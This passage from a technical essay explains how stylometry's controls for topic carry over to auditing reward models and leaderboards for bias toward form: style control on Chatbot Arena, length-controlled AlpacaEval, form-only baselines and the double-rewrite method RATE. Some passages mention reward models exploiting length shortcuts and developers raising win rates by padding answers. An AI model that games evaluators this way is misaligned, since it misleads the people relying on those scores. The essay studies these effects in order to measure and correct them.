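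The resulting model's accuracy rose considerably on the hard same-conversation pairs, to 0.69, and fell somewhat on the easy random pairs, to 0.71.

This control could have created the opposite shortcut. Only about 27 per cent of the same-author pairs came from a single conversation, whereas all the different-author pairs did, so a model could have learned to treat a shared subject as a sign of different authors. A model that relied on this rule would have done much worse on the random pairs, where the rule fails, but the trained model did slightly better on them. The control also leaves some clues in the content. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors.

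### Making style compete with content

A high verification score does not show whether a model gives more weight to style or to content when the two conflict. Wegmann and colleagues built a test for this from sentences whose style they already knew. Suppose the anchor sentence is "u know when the shop shuts?" The model must decide which of two sentences is closer to it: "Could you tell me when the shop closes?", which has the same content, or "that film was sooo boring lol", which has the same informal style. The model passes if it chooses the sentence about the film.

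| Model | Share of choices that followed style |
|---|---|
| Language model before any authorship training | 0.05 |
| Trained with random different-author comments | 0.24 |
| Trained with comments from the same subreddit | 0.32 |
| Trained with comments from the same conversation | 0.42 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so even the best model followed content more often than style. Its accuracy varied widely with the kind of style, from 69 per cent when the styles differed in formality to only 4 per cent when they differed in the use of contractions such as "don't". The wrong option also often shares most of its words with the anchor, which makes the test hard.

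A model that avoided shared content would get a perfect score without recognising any style, so Wegmann and colleagues advise reading this result together with others. They also ran an easier version in which content could not help. The trained models all scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on it, while the original language model scored 0.80, so the original could already detect these styles fairly well. Training with conversations made the model give style more weight relative to content, but did not make it better at detecting style. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, later used embeddings from this work to distinguish human writing from language model output.

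### Parallel texts

Comments in one conversation share a topic but rarely say the same thing. Parallel texts control for content more closely because they express the same content in different styles. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tell which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. They could adjust how much a passage's content revealed about its translation by choosing which passages to include from each one.

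They measured this with an overlap parameter:

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know which passage it is. Suppose we have 100 passages from each of two translations, and 40 of the passages appear in both. H(S) is then one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Once we know the passage, the whole bit remains if it appears in both translations, and no uncertainty remains if it appears in only one. On average 0.4 bits remain, so knowing the passage removes 0.6 bits and α = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With two or more equally represented translations, α is the share of passages they have in common.

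| Overlap in training (α) | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy when content gives no clue (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The two accuracy columns move in opposite directions. A researcher who tested each model only on data like its training data would choose the model trained without overlap, which does little better than guessing when it cannot rely on content. The model trained with full overlap scored between 86 and 89 per cent at every level of overlap in the test. Partial overlap also helped, which matters because natural data seldom contain complete sets of parallel texts.

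Liu and colleagues also tested how much content the models had kept by taking each model's internal representation of a passage in one translation and trying to find the same passage in another. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time for models trained without overlap and less than 10 per cent for those trained with full overlap. The models trained with full overlap had therefore largely discarded the content, which was no use for their task. However, the experiment covers one type of language model and one unusual book, and the style of a translation is not the same as the habits of one person writing freely.

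### Checking the benchmark itself

A benchmark labeled as controlling for topic may not do so. One check is a content-only baseline, a system given only the content words. If this baseline identifies authors well, a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that a system has learned style. Another check is a leakage audit, which measures how similar the topics of the training and test texts are.

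The system that scored 0.95 from content words alone is a baseline of this kind. Wang describes how Sawatphol and colleagues ran it on a "cross-topic" benchmark from PAN, a long-running series of authorship competitions, and audited the benchmark for leakage. The audit found topic similarities of up to 0.97 between training and test texts, where 1 is a perfect match. The system's AUC was 0.96 on random samples from the benchmark and fell only to 0.95 after Sawatphol and colleagues rebuilt the split to control topic more tightly.

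The rebuilt split may still have leaked topic, or the content words may have revealed the authors' preferences in vocabulary. The AUC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Wang treats a high content-only score as a reason to investigate a benchmark, not as proof that it measures topic. On the original split, the content-only system got 0.874 on PAN's combined score and a system using sequences of characters got 0.927, so content words alone were enough to achieve most of the second system's score.

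Benchmarks with a strong link between topic and author can also hide changes in style. In a study Wang cites, heavy rewriting by a language model cut one system's accuracy on blogs by 66.5 points but left it almost unchanged on a set of Reuters articles, apparently because the system could still identify each journalist by subject.

### Why no feature is topic-independent by itself

Wang concludes that whether a stylistic feature is independent of topic also depends on its encoding, the scoring rule and the test split. If so, there is no general answer to whether function words are independent of topic.

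The evidence is strongest for the effect of the test split. Wang describes an experiment that sorted character trigrams into types. Trigrams with punctuation in the middle were among the least useful on news from a single domain, with 12.4 per cent accuracy, but the most useful across topics in the *Guardian*, with 46.1 per cent. The ranking of whole systems can also reverse. A neural network scored 0.87 on a benchmark where the topic stayed the same, while two older systems based on hand-picked features scored 0.64 and 0.69. On a cross-topic benchmark, the network scored 0.19 and both older systems scored 0.29.

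Wang cites two comparisons which show that encoding and scoring rules affect how well a method identifies authors. In the first, a study kept the same list of words but divided each word's count by the combined count of that word and others with related meanings, instead of by the length of the text. This raised the score from 0.908 to 0.959. In the second, models with the same starting network, data and loss used different rules to compare texts. The true author's work appeared among the top 20 results 12 per cent of the time with one rule and 50 per cent with the other. Neither comparison measured dependence on topic directly, so they support this part of the conclusion less firmly.

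The training data arguably belong on the list too. In the fan-fiction experiments, the same classifier using the same trigrams tracked either the author or the fictional world, depending on how the training set paired authors with worlds.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators. A reward model that ignores layout when scoring arithmetic may still respond to it when scoring travel advice, so a claim that it is "unaffected by form" should specify the prompts, the kind of form and the scoring method.

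### Turning the controls around

Authorship researchers control for topic to isolate style. An auditor of a reward model can apply each of their controls to form instead, to isolate content. To test for provenance, the auditor could vary the features that identify a particular model's writing in the same way.

| Control in stylometry | Counterpart test of an evaluator | Result that would point to form |
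|---|---|---|
| Topic-neutral measures | Ask a judge for separate marks for accuracy, depth and clarity, then change only the layout | The mark for accuracy changes |
| Masking content words | Remove headings, bold type and stock phrases from every response and score them again | The ranking changes although the claims are the same |
| Crossed corpus | For each prompt, score correct and wrong answers in both polished and plain versions | Polished answers score higher than equally correct plain ones |
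| Domain swap | Train a reward model on pairs where the correct answer is always the polished one, then test it on pairs where the wrong answer is | Accuracy falls, and drops below 50% if form outweighs correctness |
| Pairs from one conversation | Compare accuracy on ordinary pairs with accuracy on pairs matched for length and layout | Accuracy is lower on the matched pairs |
| Style against content | Offer a correct answer in plain form and a wrong one in polished form | The evaluator prefers the wrong answer |
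| Parallel texts | Score several versions of one answer that make the same claims | The versions get different scores |
| Content-only baseline | Predict the preferred response from its form alone | The prediction is nearly as accurate as the evaluator |
| Leakage audit | Measure length and layout in a test set that is meant to control them | Correct answers are still longer or tidier |

The baseline and the leakage audit test the data, not the evaluator. If form alone predicts the preferred responses, an evaluator's accuracy on those data does not show whether it chose them for their content.

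The domain swap is also unusual because it requires training a new reward model. Stylometrists usually train their own programs and can change the training data, while an auditor may have only a finished reward model. The auditor can still test it on pairs in which the wrong answer is the polished one, but can't find out how different training data would have changed its choices.

A more serious difference is that the author of a text is a matter of fact. Fan-fiction sites record which account posted each story, so Bischoff and colleagues could count a program's errors. The jacket question also has a right answer, but many prompts do not, and for those the best available label is a rater's preference. If the raters favoured polished answers, a reward model with the same bias would look accurate, and correcting the bias would appear to make the model less accurate. Tests that count correct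 choices therefore work best on questions with checkable answers. Scoring several versions of one answer avoids this problem, because the auditor only needs to know that the versions make the same claims, not whether the claims are good.

The analogy is weakest where form is part of quality. An ideal attribution program would name the same person whether they were writing about Prague or the theatre, because the subject of a text is rarely part of what makes someone its author. An ideal evaluator, however, would sometimes take form into account. The parallel-text test detects an effect of form even when the effect is fair, as when an evaluator favors numbered steps in a recipe, so the auditor still has to decide how large a difference the task justifies.

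## Controlling for form in existing comparisons

Most preference data consist of existing model answers and verdicts on them from people or AI judges. An auditor using these data cannot change an answer's form, but can choose which pairs to compare and can adjust for differences in form when analysing the verdicts. Both methods take little work, but with either one, the auditor can rarely tell from the data whether an answer is longer because it is padded or because it says more.

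### How a preference for length can look like accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 pairs in which we know the better answer, and the better answer is longer in 80 of them. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer scores 80 per cent. So does an evaluator that judges content and is right four times out of five, whatever the lengths. Changing the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better would change the first evaluator's score but not the second's.

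| Test pairs | Always picks the longer answer | Judges content, right four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer longer in 80% of pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Better answer longer in 50% of pairs | 50% | 80% |
| Better answer longer in 20% of pairs | 20% | 80% |
| Better answer always shorter | 0% | 80% |

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) calls features that reward models exploit in this way "shortcuts" and includes length among them.

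The auditor can find this out without a new test set by dividing the original 100 pairs according to whether the better answer is longer, and reporting accuracy for each group. The always-longer evaluator gets all 80 pairs right when the better answer is longer and none of the other 20. The overall score alone can even rank evaluators in the wrong order. An evaluator that is right in 95 per cent of the pairs where the better answer is longer, and in only 30 per cent of the rest, scores 82 per cent overall, more than the content evaluator. The drawback is that the informative group has only 20 pairs, so an evaluator whose true accuracy is 80 per cent could easily get anything from 12 to 19 right.

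### Matching on form

Matching goes further and keeps only the pairs whose answers have about the same form. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, divide responses into five groups by their number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and treat responses in the same group as equally long. Length is little help to an evaluator in choosing between two such responses, so the evaluator's accuracy on these pairs better reflects how it judges everything else.

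Matching makes no assumption about how length affects the verdict, but it leaves fewer pairs to compare with each added feature. If four features were each divided into five groups, and responses were spread evenly and independently over the 625 combinations, only one pair in 625 would match on all four. Real features are correlated, so more pairs would match, but those pairs may be unusual. Many could come from prompts that fix the length, such as a request for a one-sentence summary, and an evaluator may judge responses to those prompts differently.

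Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between two responses of about equal length reflects their content. That is a strong assumption, because two 200-word answers can still differ in headings and tone. Kim and colleagues also point out that content and length vary together in natural responses, so they write new versions of responses instead of relying on existing ones.

### Adding form to the Bradley–Terry formula

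Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates the effect of form from them. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by giving each a strength, β, which replaces the response's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started the site, introduced "style control", which adds a term for each of four differences in form:

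P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold type, and the coefficients γ₁ to γ₄ show how strongly each difference is associated with winning. The fit estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calculates each difference as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f is the length or the count, and then rescales it. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a difference of only 0.02 before rescaling when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

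Suppose we compare Models M and N in 100 battles. M's answer is longer in 80 of them and wins 48 of those. It is shorter in the other 20 and wins 8. M wins 56 per cent overall and looks stronger, but the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time whichever model wrote it. If z is 1 when M's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the formula fits these votes exactly with γ ≈ 0.41 and β_M − β_N = 0, which means the two models are equally strong after controlling for length.

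This only works because M's answer was sometimes the shorter one. If it had been longer by the same amount in all 100 battles, the formula would have fitted equally well whether we attributed M's lead to strength, to length or to any mixture of the two.

In the real votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a lead of one unit on the rescaled length measure raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the association between length and winning. A coefficient for one feature of form is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other features were in the regression.

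The control also changed the ranking, although the same model stayed in first place. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

An auditor can apply the same formula to a reward model by replacing the visitors' votes with the reward model's choices. If the test set has known correct answers, a term for correctness can replace the models' strengths.

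### Controlled rankings since 2024

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, had adopted a similar control a few months earlier. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and developers could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. To correct for this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the difference in length set to zero.

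*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that controlling AlpacaEval for answer length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that the controlled ranking better predicts the Arena's. It is weaker evidence that the control isolates content, because the Arena's voters also favoured longer answers and its ranking did not yet correct for this.

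Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses style control. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to add features to it. A public dataset from Arena includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. But in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula by default, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

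In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Voters may like an answer that sounds like the conversation so far, or a model may be better at continuing its own organisation's work, and the organisation term absorbs both effects.

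Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another ranking built from votes in ordinary chats. The ranking controls for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load. In the raw data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their opponent's won 20 per cent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often writes long answers, from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, from 9th to 5th.

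### Predicting preferences from form alone

A form-only baseline, the counterpart of stylometry's content-only baseline, predicts which answer is preferred using only the form of the two answers. Andy Liu (2026) built one for about 98,000 Chatbot Arena battles, using logistic regression on 11 measures of each answer, including word count, sentence length, headings, bold type, bullet points and scores for hedging and flattery. Its AUC, the chance that it ranked a random win above a random loss, was 0.656. Word count was by far the best predictor. Flattery had no detectable effect, and bullet points counted slightly against an answer.

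Better models may write longer answers, so Liu repeated the analysis on battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The baseline's AUC fell to 0.585, while the AUC of a baseline given only the models' identities fell to 0.53. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, but this is stronger than the evidence supports. Two models with the same win rate can still give answers of different quality to one prompt, and the longer answer may be the better one. The win rates used for the matching also include any votes that the models won through the form of their answers.

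Some of the measures also reflect content. A count of code blocks, for example, may show whether an answer contains the program the user asked for. The baseline's mistakes are still useful, because in the pairs it gets wrong, form favours the worse answer. Measuring an evaluator's accuracy on those pairs extends the division of pairs by length to many features at once.

### Three checks on one benchmark

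Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, checked their benchmark for shortcuts of this kind. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met a list of that user's particular needs (the chosen answer) and another that deliberately avoided them (the rejected answer). Human raters scored both highly for general quality, although the chosen answers averaged at least 4.89 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.55. The best evaluator did not exceed 76 per cent accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

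Ma and colleagues first measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, a score based on the single words that two texts share. The two answers in a pair scored about 0.4. Chosen answers overlapped with the user's list of needs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as rejected ones, so the pairs differ in the intended content. But two answers to the same question will share many words anyway, and ROUGE-1 doesn't measure headings, lists or tone.

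The next check was a pair of form-only baselines. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, and the other used token count, sentence count, average sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Neither exceeded 65 per cent in any subject area, and Ma and colleagues infer that style cannot reliably separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. However, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the reward models did not do much better than the baselines:

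| System | Average accuracy over the three subject areas |
|---|---|
| Function words only | 63.6% |
| Length, sentences, punctuation and vocabulary only | 63.5% |
| Six reward models, in the paraphrase test | 59.5% to 68.0% |
| The same six, in the main results | 54.4% to 70.9% |

Three of the six reward models scored below both baselines in the paraphrase test, and one did in the main results. The comparison slightly favors the baselines, because they trained on pairs from this benchmark. It also may not isolate style. Mikros and Argiri showed that function words can vary with topic in Greek newspaper articles, although Ma and colleagues say that these words exclude content by construction. An answer that addresses a user's own situation may well use "you" and "your" more often. Still, the scores show that an evaluator could come fairly close to a typical result on this benchmark without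 considering the user's needs.

For the last check, another language model paraphrased every response, changing the vocabulary and syntax while keeping the meaning. The average overlap within pairs fell from 0.404 to 0.344, and the accuracy of the six reward models changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, so they did not depend much on the exact wording. But if the chosen answer was longer or better organised before the paraphrase, it probably still was afterwards. Individual choices could also have changed without affecting accuracy, for example if a reward model switched from right to wrong on 100 pairs and from wrong to right on another 100.

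Together, the checks make a shortcut based on particular phrases unlikely, but they don't rule out one based on length or organisation. Ma and colleagues attribute reward models' ability to beat guessing without knowing the user to an overlap between personal needs and general preferences, and "structural clarity" is one of their examples.

### Is what remains substance?

People often read a controlled ranking as a ranking by content. The inference has three premises:

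1. The analysis includes every feature of form that affects the verdicts.
2. Each feature affects them in the way that the analysis assumes.
3. Form is not a route by which content affects the verdicts.
4. Therefore, any difference that remains after the control is a difference in substance.

The Arena's history counts against premise 1. The original four features don't measure tone, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Adding features until the ranking stops changing would give some reassurance, but only about unmeasured features that resemble the measured ones. A longer list also risks controlling for content as well as form. LMSYS suggests that a list could include words associated with refusal, but controlling for those words would remove content, because whether a response refuses a request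 is part of what it does.

Premise 2 fails if the formula has the wrong functional form. Style control assumes that a given proportional difference in length has the same effect on every prompt. If greater length helped on requests for an essay and hurt equally on requests for a single fact, one coefficient for both would be close to zero, wrongly suggesting that length did not matter. Arena's decision about search is evidence that such differences exist, as is Liu's finding that the coefficient for word count was 76 per cent lower in close battles.

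Researchers also have to choose a scale for differences in length. AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and then applies tanh, a function that flattens out for large values. If the standard deviation is 300 tokens, answers of 1,000 and 500 tokens differ by 0.93 on this scale, and answers of 100 and 50 tokens differ by 0.17. On the Arena's scale, the two differences are identical. Researchers can address this by fitting flexible curves, estimating separate coefficients for each type of prompt, or checking the result against matched pairs. These methods work well when there are enough votes for each type of prompt.

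### When the control removes content

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because making an answer fuller often makes it longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes part of the quality difference that the ranking is supposed to measure, which statisticians call over-control. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since positive sentiment may go with better answers.

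Suppose now that all 100 questions put to Models M and N are about medicines. In each battle, exactly one answer includes an important warning about side effects, which makes it the longer answer. M gives the warning in 80 battles and N in 20. Voters choose the answer with the warning 60 per cent of the time, and they do so because of the warning. The lengths and votes are the same as before, so the regression again gives the models equal strength, even though M gives the warning four times as often. That result would have been right if the extra words had been padding that voters happened to like.

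Matching has the same problem. If we kept only pairs of equal length, we would discard every battle in which one model gave the warning and the other did not.

Some models have a "thinking" version, which works on a problem for longer before it answers. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th, and the ordinary version fell from 2nd to 4th. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, in which case the control removes a bias. But thinking versions also beat ordinary ones on the harder prompts. Where the extra time produced a better answer, the control may remove credit that the model had earned.

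One option is to measure content too, by adding a term for the warning to the regression. The coefficient for length would then reflect only the remaining effect of length. Someone would have to label the content, and the data would have to include some short answers with the warning and some long answers without it. The example has neither, so even perfect labels would not separate the effect of length from that of the warning.

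Another reply is that a length-controlled ranking measures only how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* cites earlier work on the subject. This may be what a developer needs to know before putting a model in an app with a strict word limit, but it doesn't show which model gives better answers when each is free to choose its own length.

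Leaderboard organisers can defend length control on more practical grounds. *RainbowPO* reports that it made AlpacaEval much harder to game by writing more. An organiser might reasonably accept that some full answers get too little credit if the ranking does not encourage padding. This justifies using the control, but it does not show that the remaining differences reflect substance.

Publishing rankings with and without the control, as Arena does for four of its leaderboards, shows readers how much the control changes them. A model that leads in both is a safer choice than a model that leads in only one. But a model's true position could still lie outside the range of the two, because a preference for something unmeasured, such as a confident tone, could distort both rankings in the same direction.

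LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In the medicines example, a trial would have to pad some of the answers that lack the warning, or shorten some that include it while keeping the warning, and then ask voters to choose again.

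## Rewriting responses to change one property at a time

The padded and shortened answers in the medicines example would be counterfactual rewrites, which are versions of a response edited to change only one property. Auditors usually have a language model do the editing, which is cheap, but the model often changes other properties too. The effect of these off-target changes on the reward can be mistaken for the effect of the intended change, and most of the work in this method is separating the two.

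### The effect to measure

Let W be 1 if a response has the property and 0 if it does not. Each response to a prompt x has two possible versions, y(1) with the property and y(0) without it, which are identical in every other way. The treatment effect, often called the average treatment effect (ATE), is then:

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average taken over only the responses that already have the property. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is taken over only those that lack it.

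The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU) can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for a numbered list in how-to answers and nothing elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the answers with lists are how-to answers, the ATT is 0.4. If only 10 per cent of the answers without lists are how-to answers, the ATU is 0.05. The ATT measures how much the existing lists contribute to scores, while the ATU measures how much a policy could gain by adding lists to answers that lack them.

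An auditor also has to decide whether a property's effect should include the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. *Text-Transport* (2023) includes them and calls the result the natural effect. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so an effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead defines an isolated effect, which compares texts with and without the property while keeping the distribution of the rest of the text the same. An audit of form needs the isolated effect, because the natural effect of polish would include the effect of any correctness that tends to come with it.

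### From one rewrite to two

The data contain only one version of each response, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls it intractable to generate the ideal second version, in which only one property changes. There are three ways to estimate that property's effect on the reward without this ideal version.

The naive estimator compares existing responses:

naive = (average score with the property) − (average score without it)

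This mixes the property with everything that varies along with it. The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with an edited copy. Write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of y that removes the property and Re(y, 1) for one that adds it. Leaving out the prompt, the difference for each response is:

- with the property: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))
- without the property: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y)

Reber and colleagues use a double rewrite in their method, RATE. They rewrite the response, then rewrite the result back, and compare the two rewrites with each other:

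- with the property: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))
- without the property: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The comparison no longer uses the original response's score. Averaging the differences over responses that originally had the property estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), averaging over those that lacked it estimates the effect on the untreated (ATU), and weighting the two by group size gives the average treatment effect (ATE). Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the responses and told it to change only the property. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

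One of those reviews shows why the second rewrite matters. The property was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. Reber and colleagues had added typos to 30 per cent of the words in the reviews that start with a vowel.

| Version | Opening | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great" | No | −5.6 |

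The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2, so starting with a vowel seems to lower the reward by two points. But GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, without being told to. In the double rewrite, both reviews are spelled correctly, and the difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that this works in general under two assumptions. They divide a response into the property W, the features Z that the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and the features ξ that it may alter, such as spelling. The first assumption is that every rewrite draws new values of ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the property or removes it. The second is that the score splits into two parts that add up:

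r = f(W, Z) + g(ξ)

Take a response that has the property, and let ḡ be the average of g over the rewriter's output. On average, the scores are:

- original: f(1, Z) + g(ξ)
- rewrite: f(0, Z) + ḡ
- rewrite of the rewrite: f(1, Z) + ḡ

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves the effect of the property, f(1, Z) − f(0, Z). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the same effect plus g(ξ) − ḡ, the difference between the original's spelling and the rewriter's. In the review, the effect is 0 and g(ξ) − ḡ is −2. The argument for responses without the property is the same with the signs reversed.

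The rewriter can therefore be inaccurate, as long as it is equally inaccurate in both directions. The errors cancel on average but not for every response. Another review in the same experiment scored −5.2 after one rewrite and −5.1 after two, a difference of 0.1 where the true effect was presumably zero. If the scores are bounded and the responses are independent samples, the typical error from such noise halves when the number of responses quadruples. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that real rewriters always meet them.

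### Tests with a roughly known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on real texts after introducing a correlation into them. In the first experiment, they varied the share of misspelled words in reviews beginning with a vowel and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. As the share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

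The second experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be about zero. The researchers increased the correlation between length and sentiment in steps, from a set where half of the reviews of each sentiment were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate changed with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became more negative as the correlation grew, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

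These experiments are good tests of whether RATE removes a correlation in the data, but weaker tests of its first assumption. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when rewriting in either direction, so the first experiment meets the assumption almost automatically. In the second, the rewriter may well have added facts when lengthening and deleted them when shortening, but facts should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score. The assumption is harder to meet with a reward model that rewards those facts. A third experiment used a real reward model, ArmoRM, and measured the effect of helpfulness while varying the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, but the true effect was unknown, and an estimate with a constant error would have stayed constant too.

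### What happened to the effect of length

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the "length bias" attributed to reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was a version of FsfairX modified to reduce several biases, including length bias. Under RATE, its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the changes may have led it to penalise complexity.

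Their paper also prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of answers to everyday questions, with ArmoRM's score for each version. Four started out short and four long. Averaging the printed scores gives:

| Answers | Original | After one rewrite | After rewriting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers, lengthened and then shortened | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Four long answers, shortened and then lengthened | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

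Across the eight answers, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.019, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but one shows why the two estimates can differ. It was a short paragraph about shooting games, written without capital letters, and GPT-4o tidied it while lengthening it. Most of the gain in reward remained after the answer was shortened again, so the gain came mostly from the tidying.

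The results for long answers are harder to interpret. Their reward fell slightly when GPT-4o shortened them and did not recover when GPT-4o lengthened them again. Perhaps the shortening removed details that GPT-4o could not restore. The double rewrite would then compare a short answer with the same answer plus padding, and the estimate would leave out the effect of the lost details. A small effect of length under RATE is therefore good evidence that padding adds little reward, but weaker evidence about answers that are longer because a person or model had more to say.

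### When the error depends on the direction

The first assumption fails whenever adding a property also adds something else that removing the property takes out. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each relevant fact and nothing for extra words. A rewriter adds one relevant fact when told to lengthen an answer and deletes one when told to shorten it. Each pair then differs by one fact, so the double rewrite wrongly estimates the effect of length as 0.5 points. In the notation above, ḡ is now ḡ₁ for rewrites that add the property and ḡ₀ for rewrites that remove it. The estimate is too high by ḡ₁ − ḡ₀ in both groups of responses, so more data does not help.

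The second rewrite can increase the error. If the originals with and without the property are equal in number and otherwise alike, the error in the single-rewrite estimate is (ḡ₁ − ḡ₀) / 2, half the error in the double-rewrite estimate. The second rewrite is worth doing when the originals differ in ways that the rewriter evens out, as with the typos.

Rewriting a response twice cancels some errors but not others, as two HH-RLHF conversations show. GPT-4o rewrote the responses to change their sentiment. In the first conversation, the assistant had said it didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. Told to make this positive, GPT-4o answered the question instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The negative rewrite of that version still answered the question and scored 0.094, so comparing the two rewrites removed over half of the apparent effect. In the second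 conversation, the original response listed what a degree in criminal justice is "able" to do. The negative version changed this to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it back restored both the claim and the score, so comparing the two rewrites still attributes the drop to sentiment, though it may have come from reversing a fact.

Some properties don't apply to every response. A neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and when GPT-4o tried, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to find such cases, and use only datasets where the property consistently makes sense.

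A more precise instruction can reduce these errors, since the instruction defines the property. For example, "make this longer by restating what it already says" rules out the new facts that "make this longer" permits. *VoirDire* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI judges, shortens reviews with an instruction to remove only redundancy and filler, keep every fact, number, name and claim, and add nothing. The method also limits how far the length and wording may change. For some properties it uses fixed rules instead of a language model. A script that deletes the asterisks around bold text, for instance, will not also correct the spelling.

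### When the rest of the text changes the effect

The second assumption rules out interactions between the property and whatever the rewriter alters. Typos may matter more in some texts than in others. Suppose a reward model likes formal writing but penalises typos only when the writing is formal:

| | Formal | Casual | Effect of formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Without typos | 5 | 4 | +1 |

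If every response in the test set has typos, the true effect of formality on those responses is −1. The rewriter corrects the typos in its first pass, so the double rewrite compares 5 with 4 and gives +1, which is correct for clean text but has the wrong sign for the responses being tested.

The estimate therefore applies to texts after the rewriter has cleaned them up. This may suit a developer whose policy already writes clean prose, but not one who wants to know how a reward model treats students' messy answers. Fixed rules are useful in the second case because they can change one property and leave the typos in place.

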